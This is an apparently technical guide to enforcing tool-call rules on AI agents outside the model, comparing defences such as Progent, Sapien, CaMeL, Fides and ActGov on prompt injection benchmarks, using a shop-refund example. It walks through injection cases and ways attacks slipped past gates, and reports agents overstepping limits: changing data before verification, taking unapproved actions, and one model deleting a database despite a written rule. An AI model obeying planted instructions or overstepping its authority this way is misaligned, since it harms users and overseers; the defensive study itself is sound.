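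*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model, on work that required verification before any change to the data. The agent still made 4.3% of its changes before verification. Adding a single check in front of the data-changing tools reduced this to 0 of 467 changes, with no significant effect on task success. A more elaborate design, which limited the agent to certain actions in each phase of the work, left the rate at 4.4% and cut task success from 46.2% to 20.0%.

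Capable models also fail in ways that refusal tasks don't test. Sierra reports that many models take the right actions on its banking tasks but also take others that the customer never approved, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement. Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the PocketOS database despite a written rule against destructive commands.

Better models weaken the case for a gate, because the agent breaks the rule less often but the gate wrongly refuses proper actions just as often. If the shop's agent issues one improper refund in a thousand, a gate that blocks twenty proper ones may cause more trouble than it prevents. The limit on refunds is still worth enforcing in code, which can compare the amount with the order total and will almost never be wrong. But a rule that customers may return only "unused" goods would need so many exceptions in code that a good model with a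 clear instruction will probably apply it better.

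## How can rules on tool names and arguments be enforced outside the model?

Software outside the model can hide a tool from the agent, reject calls whose arguments have the wrong form, or check each argument's value against what the current task permits. The first two kinds of rule are easier to write, but they can't allow a €40 refund while blocking a €5,000 one.

### Removing whole tools

The shop's support agent never needs the payroll system, so the harness should leave the payroll tools out of the agent's tool list. The harness should also reject any call to a tool that is not on an allowlist (a list of permitted names), because a model can still try to call a tool whose definition it has never seen, for example one mentioned in an email.

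A fixed allowlist has to include every tool the agent might need for any task. Tool filtering shortens the list for each task. Before the agent reads any outside data, a model picks the tools the user's request requires, and the harness removes the rest. If the user wants a summary of recent emails, the agent keeps the tool for reading mail but not the one for sending it, so an instruction hidden in an email can't make the agent send anything. In AgentDojo's original tests with GPT-4o, tool filtering reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%, largely because many of the user tasks only read data, while the attacks have to send or change something.

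Filtering fails when the user's task and the attack need the same tool, as they do in 17% of AgentDojo's cases. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case from the banking tasks. The user asks the agent to adjust the rent according to the landlord's notice, so the agent has to raise scheduled payment 7 to 1,200. The attacker has planted an instruction in the notice to redirect scheduled payment 6 to the attacker's account. Both calls use `update_scheduled_transaction`, so a rule on tool names must allow both or block both.

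Filtering can also remove too much. When Yu and colleagues tested it on the banking tasks, 11.8% of attacks still succeeded, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 58.3%. Their own gate, which allows or blocks each call individually, stopped every attack and reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by less than half as much.

### Checking the form of the arguments

An argument schema can restrict calls more precisely than a rule on tool names. If the harness or the server enforces the schema, a call to `issue_refund` fails when the amount is "forty" or the order number is missing.

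Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing a call that breaks the tool's schema. A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software running the model determines which tokens could still lead to a valid call and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If the schema requires a number for `amount`, the model can start a number after `"amount":` but not a word. Every completed call therefore fits the schema, and the agent doesn't waste turns correcting its format.

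Constrained decoding doesn't ensure that the values are right. If a customer hasn't given an order number and the model starts a refund call anyway, constrained decoding makes it fill in the field, and an invented number fits the schema as well as a real one. Some implementations also support only part of the schema language and may ignore numeric limits, so the server should still validate the finished call.

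Even a perfect check of the schema would accept this call:

```json
{ "order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 5000 }
```

The order number is text and the amount is a number, but the broken lamp cost €40 and the whole order came to €125. A maximum in the schema helps only a little, because if the shop also sells sofas for €5,000, the maximum can't be lower than that. The right limit depends on the order, and a fixed schema has no information about the order.

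### Rules on argument values

Many guardrail products can check values as well as types. Invariant Labs' *Tool Calls*, a guide to one such product, gives example rules that block all use of `send_email`, emails to one address, or emails to any address at one domain. The domain rule uses a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of texts. But the address and domain rules only list what is forbidden, so they don't stop emails to an attacker whose address is at another domain.

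Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, start from the opposite default. Their system, Progent, blocks every call that no rule allows. Each rule names a tool, states whether it allows or forbids the call, and lists conditions on the arguments. It can also specify what happens after a block. In simplified notation, a policy for the lamp complaint could look like this:

```text
allow   get_order      when order_id == "A-1042"
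allow   issue_refund   when order_id == "A-1042" and 0 < amount <= 50
forbid  issue_refund   when amount > 200
```

When the agent proposes a call, Progent selects the rules for that tool and puts the forbid rules first. It then checks them in order and applies the first one whose conditions hold. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call.

A refund of €40 on order A-1042 passes because the allow rule applies and the forbid rule doesn't. The forbid rule blocks a refund of €5,000. A refund of €100 matches neither refund rule, so the default blocks it, along with any call to `send_email`. Checking forbid rules first prevents a carelessly written allow rule elsewhere in the policy, such as one without a limit on the amount, from overriding the €200 ceiling.

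When Progent blocks a tool call, it can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return a message in place of the tool's result. Shi and colleagues mostly return a message, which gives the reason for the block, suggests trying other tools or arguments, and repeats the user's original task. This lets an agent that has followed a planted instruction return to that task. But the message may also reveal the limit, and an agent trying to pay out as much as possible could then request exactly €50.

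Progent's rules are written in JSON Schema, which is also used for ordinary argument schemas, so a policy is in effect a stricter schema for one task. A policy's conditions can refer only to the arguments and to fixed values. They can't look up the order total, so something has to write the number 50 into the policy and change it when the agent gets new information.

### Which changes need approval?

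Changing a policy while the agent is running is risky, because the information that prompts the change may come from an attacker. Progent therefore treats changes that remove permissions differently from changes that add them.

Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. An update from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Any other update is an expansion. Progent applies a narrowing at once but holds an expansion until someone approves it.

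Suppose the refund limit on order A-1042 changes from €50 to €20, and a later update proposes €500:

| Change of limit | A refund that the new policy allows and the old one blocks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| €50 → €20 | none | narrowing, applied automatically |
| €20 → €500 | €40, for example | expansion, needs approval |

Even if someone approved the second change, the forbid rule would still block refunds above €200.

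An SMT solver makes this decision by determining whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. A policy allows a call if none of its forbid rules apply and at least one of its allow rules does. For each tool, the solver searches for arguments that P′ allows but P does not. The search covers all possible amounts at once rather than a sample, so if the solver finds no such arguments, none exist.

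Under this definition, restoring the limit from €20 to €50 is an expansion, even though €50 was allowed earlier. Replacing order A-1042 with order A-1043 is also an expansion, because the new policy allows a refund that the old one blocked, although it allows no more calls in total. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

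The guarantee covers only added permissions. If planted text causes the system to lower the limit to €20, the change takes effect automatically and the agent can no longer issue the €40 refund that is due. An attacker can't gain money this way but can stop the agent from doing its job.

### Who writes the rules?

Writing a policy by hand for every request would take too long, so Progent has a language model draft each one. The model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the tool definitions, before the agent has read any outside data.

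Policy updates take two steps. After a tool call, the model first judges whether the call could have produced information that matters for the policy. It sees the request and the call but not the result, so text planted in the result can't influence this judgement. If the model judges that the call could have produced such information, it reads the result and drafts a new policy, which goes to the solver.

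In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack, which needs approval because it expands the policy. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name, and this narrower policy takes effect automatically.

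One of the recent messages then contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The model leaves the policy alone if it recognises the attack. If it is fooled, it proposes adding `send_email`, but the solver classifies that as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it. The attacker therefore has to fool both the model and the approver to gain a new permission.

All this assumes that the user is honest, but the shop's requests come from customers, who may not be. If a customer demands €5,000 for a lamp, the first policy could permit it. Progent also accepts fixed rules that apply to every task and take precedence over the drafted policy, and the shop would need these most. The shop could derive them from its written refund policy, but it would face the translation problems described in the previous section.

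The shop should write such limits as forbid rules. If its fixed rules merely allowed refunds up to €200, a €400 refund would match none of them, and the decision would pass to the drafted policy, which might allow it. Shi and colleagues state that the agent can never make a call that the fixed rules don't allow, but under their published procedure, only calls that those rules forbid are certain to be blocked.

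### How well does Progent work?

When gpt-4o was the agent and also wrote the policies, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another prompt injection benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In the AgentDojo runs, fixed rules allowed harmless read-only tools, while the ASB runs had no hand-written rules.

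Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion in these runs to simulate a careless user, so the solver prevented nothing. The low attack rates show that gpt-4o usually drafted sensible policies and was rarely misled by planted text when updating them.

They also compared four approval settings on AgentDojo:

- With the first policy left unchanged throughout the task, the attack success rate was 2.5%.
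- With every expansion approved, it was 1.0%. This is lower than with no updates because many updates tighten the policy.
- With every expansion refused, it was the lowest of the three automatic settings, but the agent couldn't gain permissions it turned out to need.
- With a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion, it was zero.

For the last setting, Shi and colleagues assumed a close to ideal reviewer who would never allow payments to unspecified recipients and would spot every malicious address.

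Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had little to do. But that share might be higher outside AgentDojo. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent can plan its calls in advance for all but six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, so a first policy rarely needs new permissions.

Their own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks in which the agent must adapt to what it finds, such as a request to log in before paying. It offers more tools, and its tasks take about twice as many steps. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of these tasks without a defence, 6.7% with Progent and 8.3% with tool filtering. Tool filtering removed tools that seemed irrelevant at the start but became necessary later. Progent's policies contained small errors that built up over long tasks until they blocked almost every useful tool. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%, but blocking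 almost every useful tool also makes an agent harder to misuse.

The quality of the policies depends heavily on the model that writes them. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), the security company LaunchSafe used a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to act as the agent and to write the policies on part of AgentDojo. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the agent completed 27.1% of user tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. When Sharma and colleagues had the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5 write the policies for a Sonnet 4.5 agent, the agent completed 87.6% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with or without Progent. When the smaller Haiku 4.5 wrote the policies, it completed 82.5%.

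### Are rules on values worth the trouble?

Shi and colleagues found that on AgentDojo, tool filtering let more attacks succeed than Progent did, and agents completed fewer tasks with it. They say this is because filtering either blocks a whole tool, which breaks the task, or allows every misuse of it.

Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, found a smaller difference. Shavit had a model write down which tools, argument values and order of steps each AgentDojo task called for, then replayed old logs of a gpt-4o agent to see which calls these rules would have caught. Together, the rules reduced the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3%, but they flagged at least one proper call in 40% of ordinary tasks. The list of tools provided most of the protection, and the rules on order caused the most false alarms. AgentDojo's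 own tool filter reduced the attack success rate to 6.5% on the same tasks without reducing the share of ordinary tasks completed.

Many of the false alarms involved harmless lookups. Of the 69 tools, 44 only read the user's own data, and exempting them did not let more attacks reach a harmful step. Shavit did not exempt the tool for fetching web pages, because an agent can leak data through the address it requests. With this exemption and no rules on order, the attack success rate was 4.3%. Shavit reports that this version blocks 8.8% of ordinary tasks, but the 4.3% also depends on stopping calls that the system only flags for a suspicious argument. If those calls were stopped too, the system would interrupt 27.6% of ordinary tasks. A live agent might recover from some of these interruptions, which a replay can't show.

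AgentDojo's attacks mostly need a tool that the user's task doesn't, so a list of allowed tool names can easily block them. This may be why rules on argument values seem to add very little in these figures. Sharma and colleagues measured what each defence would permit, whether or not an attack in the benchmark tried it. For every ordinary AgentDojo task, they generated calls that the task didn't need, such as an update to the wrong payment, and submitted them to the defence. Their leakage score is the share of these calls that the defence allows, weighted by harm. An unneeded look at the user's own data has a weight of 1, and an irreversible payment has a weight of 27.

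| Rules | Leakage | Attacks the rules would permit, of 609 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the tools the task needs, with any arguments | 0.355 | 99 |
| Progent with its first policy only | 0.161 | not reported |
| Progent with updates | 0.103 | 34 |
| Exactly the arguments the task needs | 0.002 | 1 |

The first and last rows come from the benchmark's own solutions, so they show what perfect rules of each kind could achieve. Even a perfect list of tools leaves about a third of the weighted harm possible. Progent leaves much less, though still about 50 times as much as perfect rules on arguments. In the rent task, for example, it let the agent set the rent to zero as well as to the correct 1,200. Progent's updates reduced leakage without blocking more of the calls that tasks needed. These scores depend on how Sharma and colleagues labelled and weighted the calls, since they could confirm only 27%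 of the labels from the benchmark.

This measure is more relevant to the shop than the replayed attacks are. The shop's agent needs `issue_refund` in many ordinary conversations, so a list of tool names would have to allow it, and only a rule on the amount could stop the €5,000 refund.

### Learning the rules from past runs

A developer can also derive rules from what an agent normally does. In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) recorded 60 ordinary runs of each of two applications, one that researches a topic and emails a summary and one that diagnoses computer problems. Their system, AgentGuardian, notes which tools followed which in these runs and later permits only those sequences. It also groups similar calls to each tool and derives a rule from each group. Numbers, such as processing time or the hour of day, must fall within the observed range, and text must match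 regular expressions that a language model creates by merging the examples.

AgentGuardian's rules were tested on 80 further ordinary runs and 20 runs with a violation, such as a hidden command in a support request. AgentGuardian caught 18 of the violations and wrongly rejected eight of the ordinary runs. Half of those rejections involved unusually long inputs or processing times. In six other ordinary runs, the agent made a mistake, such as inventing a file name, and AgentGuardian stopped it. This is useful protection, because defences built only for prompt injection may overlook such mistakes.

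The test included only 20 violations, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 68% and 99%. Some of the violations were also easy to catch, such as an email address with two @ signs, which ordinary input validation would reject.

Learned patterns can be much looser than they look. Abaev and colleagues present a file-reading rule that is supposed to limit a research agent to text files in two folders, one about cars and one about AI. Besides these two folders, the pattern also accepts any path without spaces, so the agent can read almost any text file within its working directory. When the system learned from only ten runs, its pattern for the file-writing tool accepted any text.

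A more basic problem is that limits learned from past behaviour can differ from what is authorised. If the shop's past refunds ranged from €5 to €300, a learned range would permit a €300 refund for the €40 lamp and block a justified €900 refund for a sofa. The method also depends on nobody having misused the agent while the system was learning.

Rules written by hand avoid this, and a few may be enough. *LivePI* (2026) describes prompt injection tests on OpenClaw, a personal agent that was given access to email, firewall settings and a cryptocurrency wallet for the tests. Adding seven custom rules to a set of standard ones reduced the attack success rate to zero, with little effect on 123 ordinary tasks. Among other things, the rules were meant to block or review access to wallet passwords. But the researchers wrote them for the environment where they ran the attacks, so the rules might do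 worse against attacks nobody had anticipated.

### Harm that the rules permit

If a manager tells the agent to "sort out the open complaints", a model could reasonably draft a policy that allows refunds on every open order. The solver can't detect that this policy is too broad, because it compares a new policy only with the previous one.

An attacker can also do harm without breaking a good policy. The lamp policy allows refunds of up to €50, so a planted delivery note could still raise the refund from €40 to €50. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because the user had asked the agent to book a hotel.

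Most of the ASB attacks that got past Progent used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools and seemed relevant to the task. The model that drafts the policy reads the same tool definitions as the agent, so a misleading description can deceive both. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could identify such tools without knowing in advance which ones to trust. When they added hand-written rules specifying which tools to trust, the attack success rate fell to zero.

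Some tools may bypass the gate. Progent can run as a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its MCP servers, so that users can protect an agent without changing its code. But calls to tools built into the agent, such as a coding agent's command line, don't pass through the proxy. To cover those, the agent's developer has to build Progent into the agent, which takes a few lines of code. Even then, a command line is hard to restrict with rules on arguments, because its only argument is text and many different commands can delete the same file.

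Progent's rules also compare a value with a pattern but don't track where the value came from, so they treat an account number that the user typed the same as that number copied from a stranger's email. Progent checks each call separately, so a limit of €50 doesn't stop ten refunds of €50.

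## Which misuse does a check on single calls miss?

Suppose the shop owes a customer one refund of €50, and its gate blocks any refund above €50. The agent pays the €50, loses track of the payment and makes it again. Both calls pass because the gate checks each amount separately.

To catch the second refund, the gate has to keep a running total for each authorisation and allow a call only if

already refunded + new refund ≤ amount authorised

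For the second call, the left side is 50 + 50 = 100, so the gate blocks it. This works as long as one agent makes one call at a time and every call returns a clear result.

### Shared limits and retries

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two other agents, each permitted to buy one. Both stay within their own limits, but together they can buy two items. A shared record prevents this only if checking and changing it are one indivisible step. Otherwise both agents could read "one item left" before either has bought anything. The gate should therefore reserve the item for the first agent before its purchase begins, so that none is left for the second.

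A retry after a timeout can exceed a limit in the same way if the first payment went through. The usual remedy is for the harness to give the operation a request identifier, such as `refund-A-1042-lamp`, and send the same identifier with every attempt. A payment service that supports this doesn't pay again when the identifier is repeated.

Zhou and Zhang point out that this remedy assumes a retry repeats the original request, but an agent may change its plan after a timeout. It could split the €40 into two refunds of €20 or issue a voucher with another tool. If those calls carry new identifiers, the service cannot detect that they are duplicates. The shop can reduce the risk by tying the reservation to the broken lamp instead of to a particular call, so that refunds and vouchers draw on the same €40.

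The shop should keep the €40 reserved until it knows what happened to the first payment. Releasing it earlier could allow a second payment, but holding it indefinitely could block a refund that is due. The shop has to ask the payment service what happened to the request. Withdrawing the agent's permission stops further attempts but doesn't cancel a request that the service has already received. These techniques are well established in ordinary distributed software, but Zhou and Zhang offer no measurements of how well they work with agents.

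### Rules about the order of calls

Sapien, a system from Google, enforces rules about whole sequences. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, have a model write a policy for each task before the agent reads any outside data, as Progent does. The policy can put calls in order, offer a choice between them, allow repetition, or let the steps of two subtasks alternate freely. It can also store the result of one call and compare later arguments with it, which Progent's rules on single calls can't do. In simplified form, "read the order, then refund the lamp once" might look like this:

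```text
get_order(order_id="A-1042")@order
  . issue_refund(order_id="A-1042", amount=PREDICATE(is_lamp_price))

def is_lamp_price(amount):
    return amount == order.result["lamp_price"]
```

The dot between the two calls means "then", and `@order` stores the result of the lookup. Sapien compiles the policy into an automaton, a set of states connected by the calls that lead from one to the next. This one has three states:

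| Proposed call | State | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund €40 | start | blocked, because the agent hasn't read the order |
| Read order A-1042 | start | allowed; the automaton moves to "order read" |
| Refund €50 | order read | blocked, because the lamp cost €40 |
| Refund €40 | order read | allowed; the automaton moves to "finished" |
| Refund €40 | finished | blocked, because no step is left |

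Sometimes a call could belong to more than one subtask. If the user asks the agent to forward an invoice and answer a question from Bob, both subtasks start with an inbox search. Sapien keeps both interpretations of the first search and drops one when a later call rules it out.

Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", don't specify which calls they need. For these, the policy contains a placeholder, which the model fills in from the list once the agent has fetched it. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore extend what the agent may do. Tiffany and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the user delegated that choice to the list.

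The automaton changes state only when a call returns, not when the call is checked. If a harness ran calls in parallel, it could get approval for two refunds before either had finished. Timeouts raise a similar problem because the harness has to decide whether the call counts as completed. A sequence policy therefore still needs the reservations and identifiers described above.

To test security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent. They counted an attack as blocked only if they found no permitted sequence of calls that would achieve its goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien blocked 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, while a list of allowed tools for each task blocked 83% to 87%. The difference was larger on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with more than 600 tools, where Sapien blocked 64.6% of 212 attacks and the list blocked 32.4%. The team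 wrote the Toolathlon attacks to use the tools each task needed, and a list of allowed tools can't block the use of those tools.

On each benchmark, more than 80% of the attacks that got past Sapien depended on the meaning of text. In most of these attacks, the agent made the correct sequence of calls but wrote the wrong content, such as a false statement in a report that the user had requested.

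With a policy, agents finished only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks and came within 4% of the unrestricted success rate on Toolathlon. Some failures came from wrong guesses about the data, such as a policy that required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database contained "London Luxury". The delay was more noticeable, as an average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 without it, mostly because writing the policy took time.

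### The same address from two sources

The agent is allowed to email a refund confirmation to an address that an employee typed into the request, but not to the same address copied from a delivery note, where a stranger could have planted it. The two calls are identical, so the gate must also check where the address came from.

Information-flow control records provenance by attaching labels to data and passing them on to everything derived from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. One marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. The other lists who may read the data. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and David may read another, a summary of both may go only to the people on both lists:

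{Anna, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, David} = {Ben, Carla}

Language models make this difficult because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced an output. The safe assumption is that all of them did. Under that assumption, once the agent reads one untrusted email, every later call it proposes is untrusted too, and a strict gate blocks any payment for the rest of the task.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

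CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoids this problem by hiding untrusted data from the model that chooses the calls. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool definitions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It does this before any tool has run.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It makes the tool calls and stores each result in a variable, with tags for its sources and permitted readers.
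3. When the program needs information from free text, it sends the text to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, which the interpreter tags as well.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the arguments and their tags to a policy, which allows or denies the call.

If an employee asks the agent to tell the customer of order A-1042 that a refund is coming, the program might be:

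```python
order = get_order("A-1042")
address = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Find the customer's email address in: {order}", EmailAddress)
send_email(address, "Your refund of 40 euros is on its way.")
```

An instruction in the delivery note can't add a refund to this program, because the planning model wrote the program without access to the note. But the instruction could make the second model return the attacker's address. `address` is tagged as coming from text that included the note, so a policy that accepts recipients only from the customer database would block the email. The program could also take the address from the database field instead of from the second model.

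*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that the tags can miss influence that works through a condition. Suppose a program sets the refund to €40 and changes it to zero if the customer's message doesn't describe any damage. If the message falsely describes damage, the amount stays at €40 and keeps its trusted tag, although the message determined it. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags such dependencies and, according to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), is designed to close this gap.

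CaMeL's policies also examine one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to close every incident ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the planning model's program before any tool runs. It converts the program into an automaton and searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns the path to the planning model, which revises the program. The search assumes loops can repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs.

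### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. They had switched off the policies on arguments, so this protection came from the separation alone.

All the remaining attacks crossed from one agent to another. In one case, the main agent put text from a website into its instructions to a second agent. The second agent's planning model treated everything it received, including the attacker's text, as a trusted request. When the team made agents pass such text in a separate channel that the planning model couldn't read, no attack succeeded.

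On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. If a result showed that the task needed another step, the program could take that step only if the model had anticipated it.

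The planning model also needs a description of what a tool's output will look like, because it writes the code that processes that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the returned data to every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably well. An ordinary agent can work without these descriptions, since it receives the output before choosing what to do.

### Fides lets the planner look

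Fides, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop. The planning model receives the trusted fields of each tool result, with a variable name in place of each untrusted field. It can pass the variable to a tool without reading the contents, query a second model about them, or read them itself. Reading them makes the whole context untrusted, and the gate then blocks consequential calls such as payments. Unlike CaMeL's planning model, the one in Fides can change its plan in response to a result.

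The team tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. For comparison, they also tested an ordinary agent whose whole context became untrusted as soon as it read untrusted data:

| | No gate | Ordinary agent with labels | Fides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Workspace tasks completed | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel tasks completed | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking tasks completed | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
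| Slack tasks completed | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The attack counts exclude cases that the team judged harmless or wrongly scored. Fides did worse on travel because most of those tasks were allowed even after the agent had read untrusted data, and because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks.

Hiding data can also make an agent's decisions worse. One banking task asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden, so the agent judged by the amounts alone and changed the password after finding a large payment. The policy allowed the change and the benchmark counted it as a success, even though the agent didn't know what the payment was for.

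### ActGov asks a model where values came from

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks each call just before it runs and leaves the agent's loop unchanged. The gate fills in a fixed form that records, among other things, whether the task permits the tool, where each argument came from, and whether an earlier step still needs the user's approval. A fixed set of rules, applied to the form, then determines what happens to the call.

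In ActGov, ordinary code fills in some entries and a model fills in others, including where an argument came from. CaMeL and Fides instead use software to track the origin of each value. ActGov is easier to add to an existing agent, but if planted text leads the model to record that an address came from the user, ActGov will apply its rules to a false entry.

A model writes the rules based on the tools, ordinary tasks and attacks that got through. A solver searches for combinations of entries that would violate safety requirements, and administrators review the result. The solver can find gaps in the rules, but it can't check whether the model will fill in the form correctly.

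Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with their own runs of Progent and an adapted version of CaMeL. These are the results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent:

| Guardrail | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
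| CaMeL | 20.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's score of zero on AgentDyn fits its design, because every task in that benchmark requires the agent to adapt to what it finds. CaMeL's AgentDojo score is also far lower than the losses Peters-Gill and colleagues measured would suggest, so the adaptation may have contributed.

The comparison favours ActGov, which learned its rules from half of each benchmark's attack cases before it was tested on the other half. When Zhang and colleagues applied the rules learned on AgentDojo to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of the ordinary tasks. With the rules learned on AgentDyn, it completed 22.4% of those on AgentDojo. A shop would therefore have to build its own collection of typical tasks and attacks, and repeat the process when its tools changed. Fides wasn't part of the comparison, and its published results come from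 older models, so the figures don't show whether it is better than ActGov.

### Facts without authority

Fides can relax its rules when the second model returns only a yes or no, since a single bit can't carry an injected instruction. Zhou and Zhang object that even a short answer can have serious consequences. If the question is whether someone has approved a confidential draft for release, an attacker could get the draft released by causing a false "yes".

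They argue that the gate should also consider which decisions a source may settle. A single label of "trusted" or "untrusted" is too coarse for this. In their example, the user lets an agent send a report to a partner organisation's contact. A trusted directory can identify that contact as Alice. But a document containing an instruction to copy in Bob has no authority to add a recipient, however accurate the rest of it is. In the shop, the customer's message can establish which lamp broke, but not that a manager approved a €400 refund.

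The permissions a task needs also depend on how the agent does it. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for writing a report. One processes approved records locally, while the other collects more data and sends it to an outside analysis service. A gate could grant the second plan exactly the permissions it needs and still expose data unnecessarily, because the first plan would have done the job with less. They therefore recommend looking for a good enough plan π for which

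A(π) ⊆ G

where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs and G is the set the user has already granted. If no such plan exists, the agent can ask for a specific extension. The formula doesn't settle every choice, because one plan may read sensitive files locally while another sends less sensitive data outside, and neither is clearly safer.

Telling the agent about the rules helps it find such plans. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Prudentia on top of Fides and added each tool's policy to that tool's description. Prudentia also had to justify opening a variable before doing so. With the model o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without needing human approval, compared with 50.1% for Fides.

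### Is tracking provenance worth the cost?

Someone has to assign the first labels, and the guarantees depend on those labels being correct. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a shop doesn't have a list of the attacks it will face. If it labels delivery notes as untrusted but overlooks customers' display names, an instruction hidden in a name will count as trusted. CaMeL and Fides, like Progent, also assume an honest user, so the shop can't simply label every customer's message as trusted.

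*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that separating the two models makes a task impossible when the required steps are written in untrusted data. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Fides blocks most of these tasks by design. A person could approve such calls, but then the agent would no longer work alone.

The loss looks smaller if the alternative is an agent that must ask for approval before every consequential call. Kolluri and colleagues found that such an agent completed only 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, about half as many as Fides completed with the same model. Labels let the gate skip approval for calls that untrusted data couldn't have influenced. This makes approval unnecessary only as a protection against attackers, because a call based entirely on trusted data can still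 be a mistake. Both payments in the double refund, for example, could have been based on trusted data.

The systems also differ in how much of an existing agent they change. CaMeL replaces the agent's loop with a program and an interpreter, and Fides needs a new planner and code around each tool to attach labels. Sapien connects to the harness mainly when a request arrives, before a call and after it. A running total for each order is simpler still. The shop can keep it in the payment code, where it needs no labels or extra model and will stop the second €50 refund whichever agent requests it.

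## When should another model or a person approve a call?

Suppose the shop's support agent proposes a €120 refund on order A-1042, which came to €125. The refund is within the order total, but it is high for a complaint about one broken lamp. A gate that can only allow or block the call may make the wrong choice, so many harnesses can also hold a call until another model or a person decides.

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness that makes this choice with a function:

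D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → {allow, ask, deny}

The state includes the current permission mode, such as read-only. The function checks the following in order and stops at the first decision:

1. Deny the call if it is on a fixed list of unsafe actions.
2. In read-only mode, deny any tool that isn't marked as read-only.
3. Deny the call if it matches a deny rule for the current run.
4. Apply the first matching rule from the user or the host application, or failing that from the permission mode. The rule can allow, ask or deny.
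5. If no rule matches, ask if the tool is marked as needing confirmation, and otherwise allow the call.

The shop could write rules for step 4 that allow refunds up to €50, deny refunds above the order total and ask an employee about anything in between, including the €120 refund. Step 5 is riskier. If the shop added a tool for deleting customer accounts and forgot both the rule and the mark, this procedure would let the agent use the tool without asking, even though Jin and colleagues write that unclear cases fail closed.

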